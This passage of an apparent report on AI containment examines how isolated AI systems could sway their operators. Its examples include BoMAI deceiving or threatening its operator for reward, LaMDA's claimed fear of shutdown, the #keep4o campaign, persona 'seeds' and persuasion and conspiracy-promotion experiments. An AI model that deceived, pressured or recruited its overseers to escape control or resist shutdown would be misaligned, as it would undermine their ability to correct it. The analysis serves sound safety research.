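Inside the room, BoMAI still gains by influencing the operator, because he decides the reward. It has an incentive to give a convincing solution, which will be correct only to the extent that he can tell correct solutions from incorrect ones. Cohen and colleagues do not consider such deception dangerous, because people can find the error and try again. In the next episode, for example, a team of operators could ask for the best argument against a new proposal, and become better judges with each round.

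That is reassuring about threats to humanity's survival, the BoMAI paper's main concern, but less so about smaller disasters. An operator could leave the room with a convincing but faulty bridge design, and the bridge's collapse would kill people even though BoMAI gained nothing from it. The remedy works only if somebody finds the fault before the bridge is built.

BoMAI might also threaten to cause damage outside unless the operator gave it a high reward. Cohen and colleagues reply that it could act outside only through the operator, who could defeat the threat by doing nothing after he left. But to be sure of defeating it, he would have to ignore everything BoMAI had told him in that episode, which would make the system useless again, as in Chalmers's dilemma.

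Self-fulfilling predictions are not a problem for BoMAI, because the operator gives the reward before he can see how events outside turn out. For the same reason, BoMAI has no incentive to make its predictions more accurate than the operator can recognise. Combining answers from several episodes is also safer than with a far-sighted system, because BoMAI gains nothing in one episode by preparing the operator for the next. But the operator remembers earlier conversations and could still put together a dangerous plan from answers that seemed harmless on their own.

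### How today's language models differ

The way developers train today's language models provides none of these guarantees. The first stage of training comes closest, because the model learns to predict text that people have already written and its output cannot change that text, just as a counterfactual oracle's unread forecast cannot change the outcome.

Later stages of training often break this separation. Developers reward answers that people prefer, so a model can score better by pleasing its readers, which the counterfactual design is meant to prevent. Some training instead uses automatic checks, such as running a program to see whether it works. The model then has no reader to influence, although it may find ways to pass the check without doing the task. Companies may also train later models on users' conversations, so an answer's effect on its reader can affect that training.

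Even if developers copied the scoring rules exactly, the proofs might not apply to a trained neural network. They cover systems whose only goal is to maximise a specified reward. Training a network on a reward makes the behaviour that earned it more likely, but does not guarantee that the network will pursue only that reward. A model that had acquired an aim extending over many conversations might try to influence its readers even if its training had never rewarded this.

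The fixed list is the only restriction an organisation could impose on an existing model without retraining it. Ordinary software can reject any output that is not on the list, whatever the model's aims. For instance, a hospital could have a model sort patients into five levels of urgency and show staff only the level. The model could not argue with staff, but it could still assign a patient the wrong level. The hospital would also lose the explanations and open-ended answers that are the main reason for using a language model. If it let the same staff chat freely with the model about each patient, the list would no longer protect them from persuasion.

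## People who took a chatbot's side: LaMDA in 2022 and GPT-4o in 2025 and 2026

In two cases, people talked to a language model and then took its side against the company that ran it. In 2022, a Google engineer argued that LaMDA, an unreleased chatbot, was a person and ought to have rights. In 2025, thousands of people protested when OpenAI withdrew GPT-4o from ChatGPT, and OpenAI brought it back. Both models were working systems, whereas a human played the AI in the AI-box games and most oracle designs exist only on paper.

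### Blake Lemoine and LaMDA

In the Washington Post article *The Google engineer who thinks the company's AI has come to life*, Tiku (2022) wrote about Blake Lemoine, who worked in Google's Responsible AI organisation. In autumn 2021, he began talking to LaMDA, Google's system for generating chatbots, to test whether it used discriminatory or hateful language. He told Tiku that if he hadn't known it was a program, he would have thought it was a seven- or eight-year-old who happened to know physics.

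According to Dazed, Lemoine and a colleague set out to collect evidence that LaMDA was sentient, meaning that it had its own feelings and experiences, because its replies mentioned its rights and personhood. *Is LaMDA Sentient?* (Lemoine, 2022) combines several chat sessions into one interview. Lemoine says they edited some of their own questions but none of LaMDA's replies, which include claims that it is a person and fears being turned off. In an internal version he marked as confidential, he was more careful than the headlines, writing that nobody could yet settle whether LaMDA was sentient but that people should take the question seriously.

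Google confirmed that it put Lemoine on leave in June 2022 and later dismissed him for violating its employment and data security policies (CNN, 2022). *Google Fires Blake Lemoine, Engineer Who Called Its AI Sentient* reports that Lemoine broke the news himself while recording a podcast on 22 July (Kantrowitz, 2022). Google called his claims about LaMDA "wholly unfounded".

Lemoine is the source for other parts of the story. He wrote on his blog that managers laughed in his face when he raised his concerns. *LaMDA Comes Alive?*, in the newsletter The Batch, reports that Google put him on leave for hiring a lawyer to defend LaMDA's right to exist and for speaking to a member of the House Judiciary Committee. Lemoine agrees that he brought in the lawyer, but says that LaMDA asked him to find one and that he only made the introduction, according to Lodewick (2022), in *Google's suspended AI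 engineer corrects the record*. Futurism reports that he later said LaMDA had lost its lawyer.

InDaily Queensland's *I'm not a robot* (2022) gives another reason for Lemoine's leave, that he went public without consulting his superiors. But it dates the leave to 6 June, five days before the Post's story, so an earlier breach of confidentiality seems the more likely reason.

Almost all AI researchers rejected Lemoine's conclusion that LaMDA was sentient, according to Kahn (2022), *A.I. experts say the Google researcher's claim that his chatbot became 'sentient'*. Margaret Mitchell, a researcher Google had fired earlier, said that systems like LaMDA model how people express intentions in text and don't develop intentions of their own, according to Engadget's *Google fires researcher who claimed LaMDA AI was sentient*.

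Google added that LaMDA tended to follow leading questions. Lemoine asked some in the published interview, where he told LaMDA he assumed it would like more people at Google to know that it was sentient. A program trained to continue conversations plausibly would probably agree, whether or not it was sentient. Lemoine could therefore have come to believe that LaMDA was sentient without LaMDA trying to persuade him.

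Lemoine was also a tester whose job was to examine LaMDA's output, and even a well-isolated system would have testers like him. Google said that hundreds of its researchers and engineers had talked to LaMDA and that it knew of nobody else who had made such claims. One case can't establish a rate, but if one tester in 500 would react as Lemoine did, a company with 500 testers would have a 63% chance of employing at least one such person, even though a single gatekeeper chosen at random would almost never react that way.

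Lemoine did not release LaMDA, and there is no sign that he tried to. He made its words public, sought allies for it outside the company and lost his job. SoundLogic, who released the AI in a game against Tuxedage, soon reconsidered, but Lemoine still believed that some AI systems were sentient when Futurism interviewed him after his dismissal.

### The campaign to keep GPT-4o

GPT-4o was ChatGPT's default model from May 2024 until 7 August 2025, when OpenAI launched GPT-5 and removed GPT-4o. During the launch, OpenAI had GPT-4o write its own eulogy. Users objected so strongly to the removal that OpenAI restored the model within 24 hours, according to Techzine's *OpenAI to kill off GPT-4o, along with other legacy models*, although other accounts say it took a few days.

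OpenAI (2026) later explained that some paying subscribers had needed more time to move their work to another model and had preferred GPT-4o's "conversational style and warmth". In the same statement, on 29 January 2026, it announced that it would retire GPT-4o from ChatGPT on 13 February, and this time it did not reverse the decision. OpenAI said that its newer models now offered more warmth and that only 0.1% of users still chose GPT-4o each day.

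For *The User Side of AI Model Lifecycles*, Wu (2026) collected 61,846 original posts on X with the hashtag #keep4o from August 2025 to March 2026. The posts came from 6,270 accounts and were in 38 languages. The campaigners circulated petitions, wrote testimonials and tried to keep the issue in public view. They posted most heavily around GPT-4o's final retirement, which they failed to prevent, so the number of posts doesn't explain why they had succeeded in August 2025.

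About 40% of the posts that Wu could classify gave a reason for keeping the model. The table shows how often each reason appeared in those posts. A single post could count towards two reasons.

| Reason for keeping GPT-4o | Share of posts that gave a reason |
|---|---|
| Trust, emotional support or a continuing relationship | 37% |
| The way it wrote and responded | 31% |
| Users' rights and fair treatment | 29% |
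| No equivalent replacement | 28% |
| Wider social or ethical values | 25% |
| Help with work or daily life, and a shared history | 11% |

These figures are approximate. GPT-4o mini, a smaller relative of the model in dispute, sorted the posts, and Wu has so far compared the reasons it assigned with those a human assigned on only 200 posts.

*Please, don't kill the only model that still feels human* (Lai, 2026), a separate study of 1,482 English posts from 381 accounts in the first week or so, also found more attachment than practical need. About 27% expressed attachment to the model, and 13% described depending on it for work or similar tasks. One user mourned a chatbot named Rui and insisted that without GPT-4o, "he's not Rui". Another, who ran a creative business with the model as a partner, called losing it without notice a huge blow. *The GPT-4o Shock* (2025), which compares comments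 in Japanese and English, includes similar grief alongside complaints that GPT-5 reasoned badly.

*Empathy Is Not What Changed* (2026) treats the campaign as grief over a lost attachment rather than a rational judgement that the new model was worse. That fits the user who mourned Rui, but not the business owner, who had lost a working tool overnight. Lai also found that anger about losing the choice was separate from grief. Posts that mentioned a loss of choice were more likely than other posts to use the language of rights (28% against 15%), but not clearly more likely to use the language of friendship and betrayal.

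Two of the campaigners' demands are especially relevant to isolation. About a fifth of the posts that made a demand objected to changes in the model's behaviour, a category in which Wu includes safety mechanisms and ChatGPT's practice of switching sensitive conversations to another model. Another 976 posts called for ways to preserve GPT-4o for the long term or use it independently. Some of these asked OpenAI to publish the model's weights, the numbers that make up a trained network. Anyone with suitable hardware could then have run a copy, and OpenAI could never have withdrawn it. Publishing the weights of a dangerous model would end its isolation in the same way.

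A member of OpenAI's technical staff who posts as "roon" wrote in November 2025 that GPT-4o, the model users were defending, was "insufficiently aligned" and that he hoped it would die soon. GPT-4o had a history of sycophancy and featured in lawsuits over users' suicides, so keeping it available could have been harmful.

### Claims that users spread chatbot personas

Some users did more than ask a company to keep a model running. Adele Lopez's *The Rise of Parasitic AI* (2025) describes Reddit users who believed they had "awakened" a persona, a character that the model plays in conversation. Most cases began with GPT-4o, and such cases became much more common around the start of April 2025. Lopez calls the characters Spiral Personas because spirals recur in their writing.

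According to Lopez, many of these users went on to spread two kinds of text. "Seeds" are prompts meant to bring out similar personas in other people's chats. "Spores" are files that describe one persona so that a user can bring it back later or move it to another company's model. Users also posted long manifestos, some with the stated aim of having developers train future models on them.

The posts are public, so there is little doubt that people share such texts. Lopez tried a few of the seeds on ChatGPT after GPT-5 replaced GPT-4o, and they produced a persona of the expected kind about half the time. Even before these cases appeared, some users of the companion chatbot Soulmate tried to "reincarnate" their companions on other services when it shut down, according to a study by Jaime Banks.

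The evidence for how common the phenomenon is and what causes it is much weaker. In the comments on her post, Lopez said she had recorded 115 cases on Reddit and guessed that the total was between 2,000 and tens of thousands. She had no comparison group. She also found few transcripts, so it is often impossible to tell whether the model or the user suggested spreading the persona. CivAI's *Parasitic AI* retells her findings for a wider audience but does not independently confirm them.

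Lopez compares the personas to parasites when they harm their users, mainly by reinforcing false beliefs. One commenter objected that people who think they are helping a sentient being in trouble are showing "misguided altruism", and that anyone studying them should ask what they believe. Lopez agreed that altruism was part of it, but thought the personas also inflated their users' sense of importance. She didn't think a user's good intentions made a persona any less parasitic. *Persona Parasitology*, a follow-up, notes that writers have mostly used the parasite comparison to describe the phenomenon, and considers what the comparison would predict.

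The personas could spread without anybody planning it. If models produce many different personas and a few happen to encourage users to post about them, more people will see and copy those few, just as chain letters spread because they include a request to pass them on. Lopez thinks it most likely that the behaviour arose in roughly this way and that the personas are mostly not malicious, although she doesn't rule out deliberate action by the AI.

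An air gap would not stop a seed or a spore, since a reader could copy one onto paper and walk out with it. But the paper would contain only a description of a character for some other model to play. The original system's weights and abilities would remain in the room. That makes a spore far less dangerous than an escape, unless it also contains something harmful, such as instructions for a weapon.

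The users Lopez described believed that a persona could move between models, while many of the #keep4o campaigners believed that theirs could exist only in GPT-4o. Lai suggests that this belief partly explains why the campaigners rarely discussed moving to another service and instead pressured OpenAI. Readers' beliefs about what a system is may therefore affect what they do for it.

### Acting for a system that has no plan

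Nobody has shown that LaMDA or GPT-4o planned to win defenders, and GPT-4o's warmth is enough to explain much of the attachment. But Lopez remarks that future models will learn from text describing the August campaign that it worked. A more capable and misaligned model might then seek such support on purpose, though neither episode tests this prediction.

Claims of sentience probably help move people to act, and today's chatbots make such claims. *Characterizing Delusional Spirals through Human-LLM Chat Logs* (2026) examined the conversations of 19 people who reported psychological harm from using chatbots. The chatbots misrepresented themselves as sentient in 21.2% of their messages, and the rate was much higher in longer conversations. Because the study selected people who reported harm, the figure doesn't apply to ordinary users.

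It would be unfair to treat everyone who took a chatbot's side as a victim of influence. Subscribers who lose a product they pay for are entitled to complain. If there is a real chance that a system can suffer, asking experts to examine it is reasonable, and Lemoine's internal document asked for roughly that. One commenter on Lopez's post argued that adults should be free to speak up for AI personas.

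But a reader with good reasons can still act unsafely. In the game that pinkgothic published, the gatekeeper released the AI because he could no longer answer the argument that confining it was cruel. A conscientious person may be more open to that argument than a callous one. A developer could give worried staff a way to raise concerns internally, so that going outside the company is not their only option. Lemoine says he went to his managers before he went outside the company.

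The campaigners also had power that most people reading an isolated system's output would lack, because they were paying customers of a company with competitors. A laboratory's sealed system has no customers to speak up for it, only a few staff whom the laboratory can overrule or, as Google did, dismiss. But customers who run a model offline on their own laptops wouldn't need to protest, because the developer couldn't take their copies away.

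None of these studies surveyed chatbot users in general, so they can't establish how common such attachment is. OpenAI's figure of 0.1% is the closest measure, but it may overstate attachment because some people chose GPT-4o every day out of habit, not affection. It may also understate it, because OpenAI had restored the model only for paying users. If the 0.1% is a share of everyone who used ChatGPT, the share among those who could choose GPT-4o was higher. Lopez cites 190 million daily users in 2025, and 0.1% of that would be 190,000 people, about 30 times the number of accounts that posted under #keep4o.

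## Persuasion contests between AI and expert humans

Nobody knows what Lemoine or the GPT-4o campaigners would have believed if they had never talked to a chatbot. But researchers can measure the average effect of a conversation that tries to change people's minds by randomly assigning some people to have one and comparing them with people who didn't. The largest experiments on AI persuasion come from researchers at Oxford, several other universities and the UK's AI Security Institute, a government body that tests advanced models. In 2025 they published one set, on what makes a model persuasive, in the journal *Science*. In 2026 they released another, in which models competed with champion debaters and professional fundraisers.

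### What makes a model persuasive

In *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI*, Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues (2025) asked UK adults to rate their agreement with a political statement from 0 to 100. Participants then discussed the statement with one of 19 language models instructed to persuade them, and rated their agreement again. The experiments covered 707 issues, and conversations lasted nine minutes on average. The University of Oxford's *Study reveals how conversational AI can exert influence over political beliefs* (2025) reports nearly 77,000 participants, while Simon (2026), in *AI is a worryingly-good persuader. But don’t panic, yet*, reports more than 42,000. The larger figure probably counts people once for each of the three experiments they joined.

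On average, people who had a persuasive conversation moved 9.4 points further than the control group, who had none. The table shows how much each change added to the effect.

| Change | Added effect |
|---|---|
| A conversation instead of a single 200-word message | 2.9 to 3.6 pp |
| The March 2025 version of GPT-4o instead of the August 2024 version | 3.5 pp |
| Sending the most persuasive of 12 or more draft replies (open models) | 2.3 pp |
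| The same method with commercial models | 0.6 pp |
| Instructions to use facts and evidence | 2.3 pp |
| Ten times as much computing power in training | 1.6 pp |
| Information about the reader | 0.4 pp |

The two versions of GPT-4o were about the same size but differed in post-training, the later stages in which a developer shapes how a model behaves. Outsiders can't see what OpenAI changed, but the newer version's gain in persuasiveness was more than twice what the researchers would expect from a tenfold increase in computing power. A routine update can therefore make a model measurably more persuasive without its users knowing.

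Hackenburg and colleagues also tested ways to make models more persuasive. They trained a second model on 56,283 earlier conversations to predict how far each draft reply would shift the reader's view, then sent the draft it rated most persuasive. This raised the effect of Llama 3.1 8B, a small model that anyone can download, from about six points to nine, level with the August 2024 version of GPT-4o. A model of that size can run on a laptop, so even a modest offline product could be as persuasive as a recent leading commercial model. Training models to imitate the most persuasive earlier conversations did not reliably make them more persuasive.

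The models used eight strategies, and presenting many facts and pieces of evidence worked best. Each additional checkable claim was associated with about 0.3 points more persuasion. Two techniques that political scientists have studied closely did worse than telling the model to be as persuasive as it could. One was presenting a policy in terms of the reader's moral values. The other was deep canvassing, in which the persuader encourages people to talk about their own experiences.

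Personal information about participants helped surprisingly little. Some models knew what a participant thought at the start and why, and some had also learned from details such as age and political party, but this never added more than one point. One of an isolated system's handicaps is that it knows little about its readers, but this seems to matter little on political questions.

The most persuasive models were also less accurate. An automated check, which agreed well with professional fact-checkers, rated 81% of all claims as accurate. But when the researchers told the March 2025 version of GPT-4o to rely on facts, only 62% of its claims were accurate, compared with 78% under other instructions. The false claims don't seem to have made the models more persuasive, because a model told to make up information produced more of them without persuading people more. They look more like a by-product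 of making many claims. Hackenburg and colleagues estimate that a model with every setting chosen for persuasion would move people by 15.9 points, or 26.5 points if they disagreed at the start, and that about 30% of its claims would be inaccurate.

### Four contests with human persuaders

A nine-point shift is hard to interpret without knowing how far a skilled human could move people in the same conversation. *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* made that comparison in four experiments between October 2025 and May 2026, across 18,978 conversations. In the first three experiments, participants discussed one of ten UK policy proposals with either a person or one of six leading models. The control group chatted with an AI about a non-political topic.

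The researchers paid the humans well and let most of them prepare. Professional canvassers, for example, earned £140 an hour. Everyone except the ordinary members of the public also competed for prizes of £250 to £1,000.

| Human persuaders | Hourly pay and bonus per conversation | Preparation | Humans' effect | AI's lead |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 132 ordinary people | £12, no bonus per conversation (£10 for the top tenth) | None | 4.7 pp | 8.2 pp |
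| 87 top performers from a persuasion tournament | £24, plus about £8 | 4 days' notice, 3 hours of practice | 7.2 pp | 5.6 pp |
| 56 elite debaters | £30, plus about £8.50 | 3 weeks' notice, 8 hours of paid research, 1.5 hours of practice | 8.3 pp | 4.6 pp |
| 43 of those debaters after coaching | £30, plus about £10 | 16 hours of paid preparation and 7 hours of practice in total | 9.7 pp | 4.1 pp |
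| 19 professional canvassers | £140, no bonus per conversation | 7 days' notice | 6.9 pp | 5.9 pp |

The tournament had 1,154 entrants and four rounds. The debaters had all reached at least the semi-finals of a major international competition. They chose the proposals that every group argued for. The canvassers came from a UK fundraising firm and had typically held around 10,000 canvassing conversations.

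In the second experiment, 43 debaters returned to study the AI that had beaten them. They practised against it, read its instructions and saw what it would have written at any point in their earlier conversations. Their own persuasive effect rose by only one point, which could be chance. Compared only with the AI's results in the same experiment, they trailed it by 6.0 points before the coaching and 4.1 after.

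The researchers estimated a separate effect for each of the 275 human persuaders in the first two experiments, and even the best, a coached debater, came out four points below the AI. Among participants who opposed a proposal at the start, 48% supported it after talking to the AI, compared with 24% to 34% after talking to the different human groups. The AI's lead was a little smaller among participants who knew more about the issue, at 5.4 points compared with 7.0 among those who knew less.

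In the fourth experiment, participants received a £1 bonus and could give any part of it to Save the Children. Their conversation partner was either Claude Opus 4.6 or one of 18 canvassers from a firm that had raised more than £800,000 for the same charity. Compared with a control conversation, Claude increased the average gift by 21.3 pence and the canvassers by 6.6 pence.

That makes the AI more than three times as effective, but the ratio is uncertain because the canvassers' true effect could be from 1.5 to 11.6 pence. The lead of about 15 pence is much more certain. Linch (2026), in *Current AIs out-persuade professionals in lab settings*, an essay for the research organisation Forethought, objects that giving away part of a pound may not predict how people make real donations. The experimenters also describe the stakes as low. When a person gives up 20 pence of a bonus he received minutes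 earlier, it shows only that text can change his behaviour when almost no money is at stake.

### Why the AI won

An elite debater took about 95 seconds to write a 54-word reply, while the AI began to answer in less than a second and wrote 294 words. The AI made about 37 checkable claims per conversation, which would be one every 23 seconds over the median conversation length of 14 minutes.

The researchers tested whether this volume of claims explained the lead by holding the AI to roughly the debaters' message length and making readers wait about 92 seconds for each reply. The number of claims fell to about 12 per conversation, and the AI's lead over the coached debaters fell from 4.1 points to zero.

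The participants' ratings of their partner suggest why. When the AI had to be brief, its scores for making strong arguments and for teaching the reader something each dropped by about 12 points, while its scores for making people feel understood and for being enjoyable company dropped by only six or seven. So the limit made the AI less informative much more than it made it less charming.

Across the 13 groups of human and AI persuaders in the first two experiments, the average number of claims accounted for 89% of the differences in how persuasive the groups were. Once the researchers allowed for the number of claims, they found no clear difference in persuasiveness between humans and AI.

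It is less clear why more claims persuade more people. Each claim might add a little to the effect, or a longer list might be more likely to contain the one argument a reader cares about. People may also take a long list as a sign of a strong case without weighing the claims on it. The experiments can't separate these explanations. They also can't show whether length or speed mattered more, since the researchers limited both together.

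The number of claims doesn't fully explain the results either. Coaching increased the debaters' claims by 54%, or about 1.6 per conversation, but they still made fewer than five. The slowed AI needed about 12 to do equally well. The debaters' claims seem to have been more persuasive individually, perhaps because they chose their points better, and the AI made up for this by making more of them.

Readers were poor judges of whether the claims were true. Those whose partner made a larger share of false claims were hardly more likely to feel that the partner had lied or made things up (correlation 0.05). Readers also felt they had learned as much from false claims as from true ones. These were ordinary policy debates, and nobody had asked the AI to argue for a falsehood.

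These results make persuasion harder to distinguish from manipulation. The participants received reasons and were free to reject any of them, but someone who reads a new claim every 23 seconds can check only a few. A slower pace would help only if they used the extra time to look things up.

### What remained months later

The researchers followed up with participants in September 2026. In the first three experiments, 2,782 people rated the same proposals again, five to ten months after their conversation. The AI's effect had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9, and the human persuaders' effect had fallen from 7.3 points to 0.4, which is too small to distinguish from zero. About four and a half months after receiving their first £1, participants in the charity experiment received another £1 to divide. By then, neither the AI nor the canvassers had a detectable effect on what they gave.

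Some of this loss may happen early. In the 2025 experiments, 36% to 42% of the effect of a conversation with GPT-4o remained after one month. The two results can't be combined into a single curve of how the effect fades, because the models and many of the issues were different, but both suggest that most of it wears off.

Changes in other beliefs may last longer. Linch cites a 2024 experiment in which conversations with GPT-4 reduced people's belief in a conspiracy theory by 20%, and the reduction lasted at least two months. People who give up a conspiracy theory may encounter fewer everyday reminders of their old view than people who change their minds about a tax, but nobody has tested this explanation.

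The small effect that remained after five months indicates that at least some people really changed their minds. Sceptics often suspect that participants in such experiments just tell researchers what they want to hear, but politeness of that kind would hardly last so long. The follow-up is slightly weaker evidence than the main experiments because only the main experiments had an analysis plan set in advance.

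How much this fading reduces the risk depends on how soon people act. Most of the effect on a voter who talks to a chatbot in spring will have faded by an autumn election, but a gatekeeper who plugs in a network cable during the conversation acts while the effect is strongest.

### Why so little shows up outside the experiments

Tadepalli (2026), in *Where is all the AI persuasion?*, found almost no signs that AI had helped win races in the American midterm elections of November 2026. Such signs would be expected if AI can out-argue champion debaters and any campaign can rent it. Campaigns had spent at least $187 million on AI-generated advertisements. Republicans accounted for about 90% of that money, yet they lost badly and did worse than the polls had predicted. A few campaigns used chatbots to text voters, and one reported that only 1.7% of the voters it contacted replied.

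According to Tadepalli, foreign influence operations have done no better. OpenAI's first report on groups that used ChatGPT for covert propaganda described five operations, none of which had passed the second level of a six-level scale for how widely such material spreads. Some used ChatGPT to write replies to their own posts because nobody else was replying.

Tadepalli's explanation is that the experiments study "easy-mode persuasion". Participants sign up and give the AI their full attention, whereas a real canvasser first has to keep people from shutting the door. Participants also treat the AI as a trustworthy source by default, and they probably don't hold their opinions very firmly, or they wouldn't have volunteered to discuss them.

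Simon, who studies the social effects of AI at Oxford, makes much the same case. He thinks getting someone's attention is the difficult part, and changing a view they already hold is even harder. He also reports an estimate that persuading one voter costs a campaign $48 to $75 with a chatbot and $100 with traditional methods, including the cost of reaching people. By that estimate, chatbots save money but don't make persuasion almost free. The UK AI Security Institute, which helped to run the experiments, agrees that nobody knows whether people would choose to have such long, fact-heavy conversations outside a survey.

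The participants were also paid, which probably made the effects larger than they would be among people with less reason to stay in the conversation. But payment is a poor explanation for the AI's lead, because the people who talked to human persuaders were paid in the same way.

The evidence from elections is also weaker than it first looks. Most of the AI spending went on advertisements, which are one-way messages, and the experiments found that conversations work better. A losing party might also have lost by more without its advertisements. Even the failed text-message campaign is compatible with the experimental results. Suppose its chatbot had moved everyone who replied by 13 points, about as much as the AI did in the contests. Since only 1.7% replied, the average shift among all the voters it contacted would have been about 0.2 points, too small for any poll to detect. Tadepalli adds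 that 10% to 20% of those who replied kept talking for an hour or more, far longer than the 14 minutes in the experiments.

The election results mainly show that few people listened to the chatbot, so they aren't evidence that it failed to persuade those who did. Much the same applies to the influence operations, and OpenAI's first report on them also dates from 2024, before the models that beat the debaters existed.

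*Persuading voters using human–artificial intelligence dialogues* (*Nature*, 2025) describes an experiment conducted during real campaigns, in which people in the United States, Canada and Poland were assigned to talk to an AI that supported one of the leading candidates. According to Simon, these conversations changed people's preferences more than traditional video advertisements do, and relevant facts and evidence again accounted for most of the effect. This weakens the objection that AI can only change people's minds about minor policies they have barely thought about. It doesn't show whether an AI could get voters' attention in the first place, because the researchers had recruited the participants.

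Linch takes a middle position. After weighing the experiments against how little influence AI seems to have in the world, Linch rates AI's persuasive ability, broadly defined, between that of an average person and that of an average professional. This definition includes building relationships, capturing attention and spreading ideologies. A 14-minute chat about policy doesn't measure those abilities, so an AI could beat every debater in the contests and still be less persuasive overall than a decent salesman.

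But Linch also thinks that experiments may understate what models can do, because ethical rules limit the experiments. OpenAI once had GPT-4o write arguments in the style of a Reddit forum where people invite others to change their minds, and raters placed it at about the 78th percentile of human contributors. Researchers in Zurich later ran the same model on the forum itself without telling anyone, and it reached the 98th percentile. Its accounts posed as a rape victim and a trauma counsellor, among others. The two tests measured success differently, so lying may explain only part of the gap. An isolated system would struggle to pose as a person, because its reader knows that he is talking to a machine.

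### What carries over to an isolated system

The strongest objection to the experiments is that the researchers paid participants to give the AI their attention. This objection matters least for an isolated system, because its operators and reviewers, like staff who use a model on a closed network, are also paid to read what it writes. Only one voter in 60 answers a campaign's chatbot, whereas operators have to read an isolated system's answers for it to be of any use. The experiments may therefore be a better guide to how an isolated system could influence the few people who work with it than to how AI could influence an election.

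The objection about weak opinions applies much better to an isolated AI. Someone who has never thought much about a UK policy has little to lose by changing his mind, whereas a gatekeeper has instructions, a job that depends on following them, and usually an explanation of why they exist. An average shift of 13 points on an agreement scale can't be converted into the probability that a gatekeeper would release the AI. People did face that decision in the AI-box games, but there were too few games, and their results were reported too selectively, to estimate how often gatekeepers would agree.

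The human persuaders in the contests were also all strangers to the participants, and the researchers acknowledge that the AI's advantage may not extend to persuaders whom their audience knows and trusts. An operator's colleagues often have that trust, so they might compete with the system better than any stranger in the experiments did.

Every model in these contests had instructions to persuade. An isolated system would make the same effort only if someone told it to or if it had a goal of its own that its readers could help it achieve. The experiments measure what such a system could do if it tried, but not how likely it is to try.

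An organisation can reduce an AI's persuasive effect by roughly a third by limiting it to short, slow replies or by replacing the conversation with a single message, but both measures make the system less useful. With short, slow replies, the AI still moved people by nearly ten points, about 70% of its full effect. In the 2025 experiments, a 200-word text had roughly two-thirds of the effect of a conversation. A long printed report might persuade people more, since it has room for far more claims.

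A compulsory delay between the conversation and any important decision looks more promising, because it imposes little burden and the effects of persuasion fade. If the one-month result applied, waiting a month would remove more than half of the average effect. The operator would have to avoid talking to the system during the delay, because further conversations could renew the effect.

Nobody has tested whether that would happen. Participants in the contests could return for several sessions, but each session within an experiment covered a different issue, so no one faced months of argument for the same conclusion. Repetition might strengthen the effect, keep it steady, or weaken it as the reader learns the system's habits and catches its mistakes. The researchers list this among the questions for future work, and it is probably the most important one for an isolated system with a single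 regular reader.

The personal stakes were also low. The largest decision anyone made was how to divide £1, so the results don't show whether a gatekeeper's fear of causing a disaster would outweigh what the system could offer him.

The experts in these contests were all persuaders. The people they and the AI tried to persuade were online survey participants with no training in how to resist. The debaters who spent eight hours studying the AI were learning to imitate it, and nobody then tested whether they had become harder to persuade. According to *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue*, researchers have found that labelling a message as AI-generated doesn't make it less persuasive. But a label is a milder warning than a trained gatekeeper would get. He would be told that the system may be trying to get something from him and that his task is to say no. An experiment could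 give half its participants that briefing, pay them for holding out and let the AI argue with them for weeks. Until somebody runs one, the evidence covers how well AI persuades people who have no particular reason to resist it.

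## Experiments in which the AI argues for something false or has a hidden goal

The persuaders in those contests argued about policies on which reasonable people disagree, so readers who changed their minds had not necessarily made a mistake. A misaligned system, or one that somebody had set up to mislead people, might argue for false claims or for choices that harm the reader. Three research groups have told models to mislead people and tested how those people responded.

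### Arguing for and against a conspiracy theory

*AI can effectively promote conspiracies unless it is truth constrained* (Costello, Pelrine and colleagues, 2026) is the largest of these projects. The researchers asked American adults to name a conspiracy theory they were unsure about and to rate their confidence that it was true from 0 to 100. Only those who answered between 25 and 75 could continue. The 3,996 people in the final sample each discussed their theory with a language model, knowing that it was an AI. The researchers had told the model either to make the best possible case for the theory or to argue against it. In three of the four experiments, they also allowed it to invent evidence. An automated fact-check classed 91% of the theories in the first three experiments as false.

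The table shows how far belief moved, and what share of the model's supporting claims were false when it argued for a theory.

| Model | AI argued for the theory | AI argued against it | False claims when arguing for it |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o with its safeguards removed | +13.6 | −12.1 | 26.5% |
| Standard GPT-4o | +11.9 | −12.9 | 22.8% |
| Standard GPT-4o, told to be accurate | +4.6 | −11.0 | 5.9% |
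| Claude Opus 4.6 | +23.2 | −17.1 | 40.7% |
| Gemini 3 Pro | +16.1 | −25.3 | 88.6% |
| Grok 4 | +20.9 | −18.5 | 82.1% |

Unless the researchers told it to be accurate, GPT-4o was about as effective at raising belief in conspiracy theories as at lowering it. One participant was 49% confident that the government spreads chemicals from aircraft to control people's behaviour, and 99% confident after a conversation in which standard GPT-4o made up evidence. Removing the safeguards made little difference, because the standard version argued for the conspiracy theory in 97% of conversations.

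The AI did produce large changes in belief more often when it argued for the truth. In the first experiment, 16% of participants moved by 40 points or more when the AI argued against their theory, compared with 7% when it argued for it. False claims also seem to have done little to make the models more persuasive. The share of false claims was about half as large for Claude as for Gemini or Grok, yet Claude raised belief at least as much. This fits the earlier finding that persuasion depends mainly on the number of claims.

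People were more careful about what they would tell others. In the fourth experiment, which tested the newer models, participants wrote a mock social media post before and after the conversation and rated how likely they were to share it. When the AI argued against the theory, the proportion who would post in favour of it fell by 24 percentage points. When Claude, Gemini or Grok argued for it, that proportion rose by less than nine points, a rise that could be due to chance. Costello and colleagues suggest that people worry about their reputation when a claim might be false. If so, readers misled by an isolated system might often keep the false belief to themselves, which would limit the harm from passing content on, but they could still act on the belief.

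### Telling the model to be accurate

In the third experiment, the researchers told GPT-4o to always use accurate and truthful arguments. Its effect when arguing for conspiracy theories fell by about two-thirds, while its effect when arguing against them stayed roughly the same.

Part of the fall came from the model failing to support the theory, which happened in about 15% of the conversations in which it was told to do so. Often it started to present accurate facts and ended up arguing against the theory, and belief in this group fell by 14 points. When the model did support the theory, the instruction still reduced its effect to 64% of the standard version's.

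Some of the effect remained because a model can mislead people with true statements. It can select suggestive facts, leave out context, or pair facts so that they imply something false. Psychologists call this paltering, and a reviewer who checked such a text sentence by sentence would find few errors. Even without the accuracy instruction, standard GPT-4o raised belief by 11.5 points in the quarter of conversations where its claims were most accurate.

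GPT-5.2, the fourth of the newer models, behaved much as if it had been given the accuracy instruction. When the researchers told it to argue for a theory and allowed it to invent evidence, it argued against the theory in 62.5% of conversations and refused outright in 15.6%. Belief in the theory fell by 14 points among the people it was told to convince.

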